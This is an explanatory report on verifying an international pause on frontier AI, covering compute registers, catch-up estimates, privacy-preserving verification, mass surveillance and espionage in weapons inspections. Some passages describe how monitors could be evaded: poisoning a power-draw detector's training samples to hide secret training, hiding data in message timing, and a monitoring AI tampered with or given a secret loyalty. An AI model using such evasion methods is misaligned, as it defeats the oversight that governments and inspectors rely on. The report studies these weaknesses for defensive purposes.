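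A register like this mainly affects cloud companies, chipmakers, universities and other large users of computing. But the smaller the clusters it covers, the harder they are to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, so they could probably find the smelter, which has 40,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Satellite pictures stop being enough well above 16 chips. To find a cluster of 20, a government would need sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with data center technicians and sometimes a police search.

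The treaty would also ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations in total and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. For further training of a model that existed before the treaty, the ban would start at 10^23. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and the smelter's chips would reach 10^24 in less than a day. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 but two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could easily break the approval rule but not the ban. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers guesses that need more study.

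### Checking what the chips do

A register can't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Inspectors could restrict training without reading any code or data by allowing only slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than serving does. For training runs that need approval, however, operators would have to open all their code and data to inspectors, who would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list.

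The monitoring described so far exposes companies' secrets but doesn't affect their customers. Once existing models are good enough to do AI research, enforcers also have to worry about what people use them for. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers software that would scan every prompt, tool call and answer for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already scan for some kinds of misuse, so adding another would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covered everything would be harder. The scan would include what people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and everyone who used a chatbot would be under surveillance even if no human read the conversations.

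Chips could instead be restricted to approved models, which would not require anyone to read conversations. But nobody can yet reliably show that a model is incapable of research, and the chip would also have to prove which model it was running. Scher finds the closest precedent in copy protection for films and music, which has a poor record.

### Monitoring research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on making or designing better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision. Members would have to prevent people from doing, teaching, publishing or funding the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

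Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, which vary widely in how intrusive they are. The mildest include rewards for whistleblowers, modeled on an American securities program that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secured offices where personal phones are forbidden, lie detectors, and undercover agents who offer people jobs on fake secret projects. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

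The number of people monitored would depend on whom the authorities consider capable of developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. The rules for monitoring the company staff would resemble those for people with security clearances. But millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and monitoring all of them would mean watching as many people as live in a medium-sized country.

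Chip monitoring cannot fully replace this. Scher cites a 2025 study of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that developing about half of them took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If they then take a new method to a large declared data center, inspectors could notice that it is not on the approved list.

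A state with a secret data center could avoid that check, and Scher considers this the hardest problem. Such a project would currently need human experts, any of whom might report it. If AI systems learn to do the research on their own, the project will need only chips, and there may be nobody left to report it.

### How quickly a small project could catch up

Carlsmith calculates how long one small project would take to catch up if it continued while every large developer stopped, using a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A project with a share *s* of the leader's compute needs log₂(1/*s*) halvings. A project with 10 percent of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, and one with 1 percent needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. The estimate's range of 5 to 14 months per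 halving gives 17 to 47 months for the larger project and 33 to 93 months for the smaller one.

Most newer estimates show faster progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess is now that the compute required falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that it falls between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a level falls once another developer has reached it. It estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly improvement between 2023 and 2025 and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers efficiency from the falling prices of open models, estimates only about threefold.

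| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | 10% of frontier compute catches up in | 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 2.8-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10-fold (Ho's 2026 guess) | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 9 months | 18 months |
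| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 7 months | 14 months |

A project with a tenth of the frontier's compute would need one year under Ho's new figure, less than half as long as under the old one.

By the same arithmetic, enforcers would have to lower their limits quickly to keep dangerous capabilities equally far out of reach. At tenfold a year, the 16-chip limit would fall to 1.6 chips after one year and 0.16 after two, which is roughly one high-end gaming graphics card. At threefold a year, the limit would reach that level in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research, since they would rather monitor several thousand researchers now than everyone with a good computer later.

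The table probably exaggerates what a small project could do during a real halt, because it assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate. Most researchers would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Many improvements also help large training runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that a decade of progress may have made very small runs, of about 10^16 operations, only 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field as a whole. This makes hobbyists less of a concern, but states could still be one, because even 1 percent of a 10^26-operation training run is 10^24 operations.

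Two other factors increase the danger. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress to better training data, some of it written by stronger models, and a secret project could keep collecting such data for as long as it could query the best public models. The table also holds the project's supply of chips constant. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which each country's compute doubles every six months. In its example, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheats at the beginning of the pause, but fewer than six if it waits two years. Because the other side has less and less time to respond, it has to monitor more closely, and after about 19 months the agreement is no longer worth the cost. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement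 not worth signing. These figures only illustrate the mechanism. The draft treaty could slow the loss of response time by capping how many AI chips the world makes each year.

The danger is that the project would catch up with a frozen frontier and then keep going without anyone knowing. Catching up would not be a disaster in itself, since the project's model would then be about as capable as those already in use.

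### Looking for projects nobody has declared

Carlsmith expects a national ban on AI research to deter most people, as bans on some biological and chemical weapons research already do. He is much less hopeful about one government proving to another that it has no secret laboratory, since a state can hide its own projects from foreigners far better than a citizen can hide one from the police. He thinks that even within a single country, the authorities would need surveillance that "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself" to be highly confident that no secret laboratory exists, even if AI helped protect people's privacy. He suggests tightening the limits on compute over time instead.

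Nick Bostrom has made the fullest case for accepting such surveillance, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn balls that are helpful or that do both good and harm, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons happen to need materials that are very hard to produce. If anybody could make a nuclear weapon at home from glass, metal and a battery, somebody among billions of people would, and police who mostly act after a crime would be too late.

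Bostrom argues that civilization in such a world might survive only if governments could watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while it was being prepared. He imagines each person wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the encrypted recordings as they came in and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who could call the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 percent of its economic output. He also wants much stronger global governance, since some destructive technologies would tempt states more than individuals.

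Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build this system today. He warns that it could keep despots in power and let a majority force its prejudices on everyone else. Even a system that governments prepared but left switched off would be dangerous, because it would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism." To reduce the danger, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate, and letting officials see only what they need for a particular decision.

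Bostrom's argument is strongest for weapons that one person can make with ordinary equipment. Frontier AI can't be built that way yet, but it could be if the compute requirement fell far enough. His argument is therefore a reason to control chips and methods early, before universal surveillance looks like the only option left. His tags would also be poorly suited to enforcing limits on AI development. Cameras that can see a person building a bomb would miss AI agents running experiments on a server, so the authorities would have to search computers as well.

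### Checking without seeing everything

Bostrom's suggestion that officials should see only what they need is close to what engineers now call privacy-preserving verification, where an inspector learns whether a claim is true and as little else as possible. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a version for whole data centers that relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash.

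Devices on every cable between the data center and the outside world would hash everything that went in or out, and the inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they would pick some at random. The operator would have to send the original data for those to a separate secure facility, which would rerun the job and report whether the results matched. An operator who had secretly trained a model could not invent an innocent record afterwards, because its hash would be wrong. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one with a probability of

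1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 96 percent,

however much traffic there was in total. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built. Simple optical splitters would copy the light in the cables, so the operator could confirm that nothing except hashes reached the inspectors. The device would also rewrite unused parts of each message and even out the timing, since an operator could hide information in either.

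This would show that the data crossing the boundary came from the declared jobs. Showing that those jobs were permitted would need a further check. A secret job could still run, though its results could not leave by cable, and guards would still have to watch the building for hidden transmitters. The system would also put privacy at risk, because the operator would have to keep the original data, including customers' conversations, for as long as the agreement required. Inspectors might never read the archive, but hackers could break into it, or a government could change the rules and use it.

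Measuring electricity reveals even less. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and trained a program to recognize permitted work. Without access to code or data, the program flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 training episodes Kimpson had hidden among the ordinary work of serving customers, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate the smelter's 40,000 chips would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine or filter the signals somehow.

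Kimpson used a very small model and did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector, but he did find a serious weakness. The detector learns from recordings made on the operator's own chips, so an operator who trains a model while the inspectors are recording can teach the detector to ignore training. In one case, adding 18 contaminated five-second samples to 340 clean ones completely hid one form of secret training, and no alarm alerted the inspectors.

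None of these tools is ready to support a treaty. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, and they think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Some chips can already run a job in a sealed area that even the owner can't see into and certify what ran there. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the available versions don't work across several AI chips, while frontier training uses thousands. Most treaty proposals still depend on human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds on-site inspectors in seven but checks built into the chips in only four. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require switching off any chips that inspectors could not verify well enough.

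Better verification tools would mostly help at declared sites, where they could let a company prove it was obeying the rules without exposing its customers. They would do very little to help find undeclared laboratories, which is the search Carlsmith finds frightening.

### Guardrails

Before most of these proposals existed, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, listed the dangers of governing AI through compute. They included threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets (which inspections could make worse) and the centralization of power. They proposed five guardrails:

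- leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing out of the rules
- develop and use methods that protect privacy
- control compute only where a risk justifies acting before any harm has happened
- review from time to time which technologies are under control
- attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control

The first guardrail would protect most people, and it would be the hardest to keep as methods improve. A 16-chip limit is consistent with it today, but a limit of one graphics card would violate it, even if the danger were the same. Officials might use the regular reviews to drop controls that had become pointless, or they might extend the rules to smaller machines each time.

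Under the draft treaty, the technical director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. This safeguard protects the two governments from a reckless director, but it would not protect the owners of small computers if both governments wanted to watch them. A legislature that took the first guardrail seriously might therefore fix a minimum size in law and require a new vote to go below it.

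### What would settle the matter

The most useful single number would be a reliable rate of efficiency progress. Existing estimates differ by a factor of ten, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research keeps accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether this happens, more than all the other inputs together. If the acceleration is real, a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips could speed up on its own, and every figure in the table above would be too slow.

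The estimates are poor partly because outsiders seldom know how much compute went into training a model, especially in the later stages. A law requiring companies to report this confidentially would help. Researchers could also repeat the experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with far more compute. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the results were extrapolated to 10^23. It would be harder to learn how fast methods would improve once most of the field had stopped working on them, and researchers may not find out before a pause begins.

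Governments could test the monitoring tools in advance. They could try the electrical sensors on a full cluster whose operators were paid to cheat, or hide a few hundred chips and see whether their own agencies found them.

Measurement can't determine how much certainty enforcers need, or for how long they need it. If the compute requirement only halves each year, a project with 1 percent of the frontier's compute needs more than six years to catch up, and chip registers with some checks on workloads could probably support a pause of three or four years. If the requirement falls fiftyfold a year, the same project needs 14 months. Governments that wanted a long pause would then have to either slow research itself, which would require monitoring researchers extensively, or accept that a secret project might succeed.

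## Whether inspection can be kept from serving espionage

Close monitoring of AI development would show inspectors much that rival governments and companies want to know. A country that opens its data centers has to worry that an inspector will report to a foreign intelligence agency, or that the monitoring equipment collects more than its makers admit. American intelligence apparently used a UN inspection system to spy on Iraq in the 1990s.

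### Hidden antennas in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could search any site in Iraq without notice, but it had few staff and little equipment of its own. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes how governments lent it hundreds of weapons experts, usually for a few weeks at a time. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, said in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that the UN had nobody who could read the plane's photographs, so UNSCOM had to recruit people from intelligence agencies.

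UNSCOM needed intelligence because Iraq was hiding a great deal. Iraqi officials said that ten scientists had worked on biological weapons before the war, but UNSCOM eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. David Kay, who led early nuclear inspections, doubted that he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence.

From 1993, UNSCOM watched Iraqi factories and laboratories with video cameras, eventually at more than 300 sites. The cameras recorded on tape, which inspectors had to drive out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, which American technicians built and maintained. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that these technicians were intelligence operatives and had hidden a second set of antennas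 in the relays.

The hidden antennas picked up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting these signals because they travel in a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next, so a well-placed relay station was valuable. The operatives put some of theirs near important junctions in the Iraqi military network. They heard mostly ordinary army business. One UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in "the troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps.

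An engineer from military intelligence designed the system. He clashed repeatedly with UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel whom Washington eventually recalled, because he told UNSCOM so little about his team's maintenance trips. At least two other technicians worked for the CIA's clandestine service. The CIA informed Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, so that headquarters staff wouldn't get in the way, but it did not inform the men who led the commission in those years, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and then Richard Butler of Australia.

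### The eavesdropping UNSCOM had approved

UNSCOM's leaders did know about another listening operation. They wanted to hear the radio conversations of the Iraqi security units that moved weapons around ahead of the inspectors. According to Time, Ritter obtained scanners from Israel's intelligence service, and inspectors carried them through Iraq in backpacks. British analysts worked through thousands of hours of recorded conversation, 99 percent of it useless. In March 1998, American agents replaced the backpacks with automatic devices hidden in ordinary objects, which sent the recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA).

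Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* identifies two critical differences between the approved operation and the antennas in the camera relays. The operation had a clear connection to disarmament, and UNSCOM knew about it. But knowing about the devices did not give UNSCOM control over what they collected. The units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings could help someone trying to track or bomb him. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported that the United States gave Butler and Duelfer the parts relevant to their work and kept other material. If the Americans heard something interesting, one official asked Time, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" American officials blamed Iraq for using the same people to protect its weapons and its ruler.

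Officials gave Gellman a different reason for the secret antennas. They wanted their own access to Iraqi military communications and did not want to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. They had considered the damage that discovery could do to arms control, but thought the stakes were high and discovery unlikely.

Gellman relied on documents and unnamed government employees, and the American government neither confirmed nor denied the story. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman as saying that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied having known. Ekeus at first doubted that it had happened, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything that didn't belong there. The next month, on Frontline, he called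 it "a fatal lack of judgment" by whoever had ordered it.

Ritter made the larger claim that American intelligence had taken over UNSCOM and used his team's findings to choose bombing targets. Butler strongly doubted that the findings were used to choose targets, because the Pentagon had so many other sources.

Iraq stopped cooperating before most of this was public. It banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October, and UNSCOM's staff left just before American and British air strikes in December. The press reports about spying appeared in January and March 1999, so they cannot explain the bans, though Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years. Kay thought Iraq's own behavior had undermined UNSCOM. But the reports made it harder to send the commission back, and it never returned.

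A UN panel advised in March 1999 that future inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission that followed this advice and sent inspectors into Iraq in November 2002.

The advice was sensible, but it might not have prevented the spying. UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors had already been told to take no orders from any government. The antennas were inside equipment the United States had supplied, and a salaried UN inspector would have looked at the same camera pictures without knowing what else the relay was doing. UNSCOM would also have needed its own engineers who could build the relays or take them apart. Tucker had recommended in 1996 that an inspectorate own some of its means of gathering intelligence, to stay independent of the countries that help it. His example was the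 U-2, which belonged to the United States.

### Iran and the IAEA

In Iran, inspectors' ordinary reports caused trouble even without proof that anyone had misused them. On June 12, 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in during the 12-day war. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* notes that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had introduced the board's resolution. In the underlying report, the IAEA listed unexplained discrepancies and failures to cooperate but said that inspectors had no credible sign of an ongoing, undeclared weapons program.

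Iran accused the IAEA of paving the way for the attack. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, stood by the report and denied that it had given military action diplomatic cover, according to The New Arab's *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on*.

Iranian politicians also accused the IAEA of outright spying, but they have not proved any of these accusations. Parliament accused the agency of passing on intelligence that helped Israel and the United States attack nuclear sites and kill key people. A senior member of parliament's security committee said Iran had found "suspicious espionage chips" in inspectors' shoes, according to Iran International's *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says* (2025). In November 2026, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said Grossi was relaying information to Iran's enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of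 sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) quotes the charge but no evidence for it. Israel said its own intelligence had prompted the strikes, so the IAEA's findings may have made the attack easier to justify without helping anyone plan it.

The agency's software has also attracted suspicion. BloombergQuint's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) described how Palantir, an American company built with CIA funding, had adapted its predictive-policing software to help IAEA inspectors see connections between people, places and nuclear material. After the strikes, PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) said that Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the report on Iran. Grossi denied that a mysterious AI platform was drawing the agency's conclusions, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary of his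 remarks. No public evidence shows that Palantir passed inspection data to anyone. But Iran presumably can't examine the software, and it is unlikely to trust Palantir's assurances so soon after being bombed.

Iran passed a law that suspended cooperation and requires its Supreme National Security Council to approve any future inspection. The last inspectors left in July 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In June, a preliminary agreement to end that war seemed to make inspections possible again, and Grossi said that it required access for inspectors. Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In August, Eslami demanded a special protocol for inspecting bombed sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of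 attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

By late November 2026, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, and nobody outside Iran could account for the country's highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have never visited one enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit on June 13, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is. On November 30, ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported that Iran had again refused inspections.

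Iran's best argument against inspections holds even if no inspector is a spy. Iran said in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and would "inevitably be informed of" whatever inspectors learned. Iran wanted a guarantee that nobody would use the information for further attacks, and the IAEA cannot give one. The agency also cannot keep much secret. Reuters described its confidential November report on Iran on the day the member states received it.

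Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would also share everything it learned with the American and Chinese governments. Both could see from space where the large data centers are, but inspectors would also learn which power lines and cooling pumps a site can't do without and where it stores its models. That would be useful to a government planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

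A treaty could instead have inspectors tell member governments only whether they had found a violation. This would leak less, but it would persuade fewer people. In 1991, Kay's team photographed Iraq's plans for a nuclear weapon. When Kay briefed the Security Council, the first two governments to speak in his support were Cuba and Yemen, neither of them friendly to the United States. They might have been slower to accept an American inspector's word alone.

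### Inspection that protects secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a much better record of protecting secrets. Its drafters had to win over chemical companies, which feared that inspectors would steal their recipes. Their main solution was managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to what they are checking.

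Suppose one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects that a pesticide factory in another member country is making nerve agent, and asks for a challenge inspection. The convention lets the host remove sensitive papers from the offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. The host can ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all, and in exceptional cases admit only one or two inspectors to a room. It can also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists. The inspectors then find out whether the factory has handled nerve agent, but not which catalyst it uses. In return, the host has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered up is not used for a banned purpose.

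Other rules cover the inspectors and their equipment. The inspectors are salaried employees of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and a country can reject individual inspectors in advance. They bring equipment from an approved list, and the host may examine that equipment when they arrive. Staff see only the confidential information their jobs require, and they sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave.

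The OPCW has made thousands of visits to commercial plants under these rules without a scandal like UNSCOM's, but it has had leaks. In 2020, an inquiry found that two former officials had breached confidentiality over its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, although the documents concerned the OPCW's own findings and not a company's secrets. An inspectorate that collects secrets from many countries also becomes a target for all of them. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers in a car outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network.

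The rules did not fully satisfy the United States either. Congress prohibited inspectors from sending samples taken in America to laboratories abroad, and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The rules for challenge inspections are also largely untested, because no member had asked for one by the end of 2025. Most of the good record comes from routine visits to plants whose owners had declared them and expected the inspectors.

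Nuclear arms inspections have also been designed to limit what inspectors learn. Under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors needed only to count the warheads on each other's missiles, so they could do it while covers hid the warheads' design.

AI inspectors could get some numbers with almost as little risk of espionage. At the smelter, they could count racks and check cable speeds with every screen switched off. They would learn how much training the site could do but very little about the training methods.

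Other questions about AI are harder to answer without learning secrets. A chemist can test for nerve agent without learning the recipe for a pesticide. But the draft treaty would have inspectors check that a training run used only approved techniques, and the techniques are what a competitor would most like to know. An inspector who can recognize an unapproved method has to understand it well enough to describe it to others. This problem is worse in safety reviews.

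Managed access also takes time. Tucker notes that short notice increases the chance of catching a violator, but a host needs some time to protect legitimate secrets. Under the chemical convention, the host can have up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them into a suspected site. Traces of nerve agent would probably survive that long. A data center's operator could erase the records of a training run in minutes, so even the 24 hours in the draft AI treaty would leave ample time to destroy evidence. Giving the operator time to protect its secrets would be safe only if a device had been recording the site's activity all along, for example by storing the hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

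### Who supplies the monitoring equipment

A permanent recording device raises the same problem UNSCOM had, because the people who build it could use it to spy. In Iraq, the people who designed, installed and repaired the monitoring system had the best opportunity to spy. They had a reason to be on the site, could choose where the equipment went, and could return whenever it needed maintenance. Visiting inspectors had far less freedom because Iraqi escorts filmed them whenever they walked through a building.

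For AI, the likely suppliers are companies in the United States and China, the countries with the most to gain from each other's secrets. An inspectorate could hire its own staff, as the UN panel recommended, but it would struggle to find experts who had never worked for a developer, and struggle even more to make its own chips. A monitoring AI that reads code and logs would get the information a spy wants through its normal work, without a hidden antenna. Its maker would only have to get the information out. Separately, somebody could tamper with the monitoring model itself.

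The best defense is probably to keep the supplier from controlling where its equipment ends up. Suppose the inspectorate buys 20 identical sensors for data centers in a rival country. The host's engineers pick five at random and take them apart, and a lottery assigns the other 15 to sites. If the supplier has tampered with one sensor, the engineers have a 25 percent chance of opening it, and it has only a 5 percent chance of ending up at the site the supplier most wants to spy on. If the supplier has tampered with four, the chance that the engineers open at least one of them rises to about 72 percent.

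In Iraq, the operatives could put their relays next to the junctions they wanted to listen to, which a lottery would have prevented. Separate teams could also install and repair the equipment. But taking a device apart helps only if the engineers recognize what they see, and if Gellman's account is right, Iraqi technicians handled the relays for years without finding the antennas. A few extra circuits in a modern chip would be much harder to spot. This favors using very simple equipment, such as the optical splitters in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, and letting the host control every cable that leaves the building.

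### Secrets that leave only once

The Iraqi army's messages lost value quickly, so the Americans had to keep listening, and every extra month increased the chance that someone would notice. An Iranian agent in Baghdad saw signs of coded transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be spying from the UN's headquarters. British intelligence intercepted that message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but the NSA gave no explanation.

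A spy in an AI laboratory might need to succeed only once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. After that, the thief can run the model indefinitely, even if the theft is discovered. A treaty provision for expelling inspectors who spy would therefore take effect too late to protect the model.

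Limiting how much data inspectors can take out would protect the model itself fairly well. If they could send one kilobyte of text a day, sending a terabyte would take 2.7 million years. Such physical limits would do almost nothing to protect ideas, because a clear description of a new training method might fill ten kilobytes, which an inspector could send in ten days or remember. To protect ideas, a treaty would have to depend on who sees the code and what happens to them if they talk. The AI inspectors that Fist and Khan hope for would avoid this problem, if both sides could trust them.

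But secrets can also leak without inspectors. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from his job at a Dutch engineering firm to Pakistan. If foreign agencies can already steal a company's methods by hacking or by recruiting an employee, inspection adds fairly little risk. As companies improve their security, an inspector's access becomes more valuable to a spy.

### How far Iraq is a guide

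When Gellman asked a State Department spokesman whether spying on Iraq would harm arms control elsewhere, the spokesman said UNSCOM was unique because other agreements are voluntary. That answer suited his government, but it is partly right. UNSCOM's powers came from a ceasefire imposed on a defeated country, and Tucker considered them far more intrusive than any that states would negotiate freely. Iraq could not bargain over the inspectors' nationality or insist on building the relays itself, whereas China could do both before signing an AI treaty.

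Unlike the inspections of Iraq, an AI treaty would also be reciprocal, with Chinese and American inspectors working in each other's data centers. If one side were caught spying, its inspectors would probably have to leave, and it would no longer know what its rival was building.

That gives a government that spies more to lose, but the secrets are also worth more. The American officials in 1996 weighed what they could learn against a small chance of discovery. If a government values the secrets it could steal at 10 on an arbitrary scale, and the treaty it might lose at 100, spying is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. If the secrets are worth 60, because they would close most of the gap with the leading country, that chance has to be above 60 percent. A country that is far ahead has less to steal and more to lose from the treaty's collapse, so the country that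 is behind is more likely to spy.

A country that joins an inspection agreement voluntarily can threaten to leave unless it gets better protection against spying, but it can also leave as soon as it suspects spying, even wrongly. Iran voluntarily joined the treaty that included its inspection agreement, yet it has kept inspectors away from its most important sites for almost a year and a half, citing accusations it hasn't proved. A country that wanted to break an AI treaty could use the same excuse, which would be more convincing if its rival had supplied the monitoring equipment.

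### Trials before a treaty

Governments could test much of this without agreeing on a treaty. One country's intelligence agency could hide transmitters in half of a batch of prototype sensors, and another country's engineers could try to find them. Nobody yet knows what proportion of the altered devices they would find, but finding 95 percent would justify far more trust than finding a third.

While negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, several governments held practice inspections at chemical plants to see what inspectors would learn. AI companies could do the same. Experienced engineers could inspect a data center under managed access, answer the treaty's questions, and then try to reproduce the company's methods from what they had seen. If a second group that had never been inside did just as well, the inspection revealed little. The trial would have to cover both simple questions,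 such as how many chips the data center has, and the harder question of which training techniques the company used, because the results could be very different.

If the United States released its files on the camera relays, historians could find out whether Ekeus was right that the Iraqis should have noticed the antennas, and how close anyone came to catching the operatives. The IAEA could let independent auditors check who has opened its files on Iran. An audit could test the claim that someone inside the agency passed on more than the reports board members were entitled to read, though it couldn't show what the members did with those reports.

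If the trials went badly, a treaty could still rely on measurements that reveal few secrets, such as chip counts, cable speeds and electricity use. Its limits would then have to be low enough that nobody needed to know how a permitted model was trained.

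## Hidden loyalties in the AI that does the monitoring

Engineers can find a hidden transmitter by taking a sensor apart, but they have no comparable way to find out whose interests a trained AI model serves. Somebody who wanted to help one side cheat on an AI agreement might therefore tamper with the monitoring AI instead of the equipment, unlike the operatives who hid antennas in the UN's relays in Iraq. This could give the AI a secret loyalty, a disposition that somebody deliberately puts into a model, without disclosing it, to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the model's principal. The principal might be a government, a company or one person. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that AI researchers have neglected this danger and should make it a priority.

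### Loyalties, backdoors, biases and accidents

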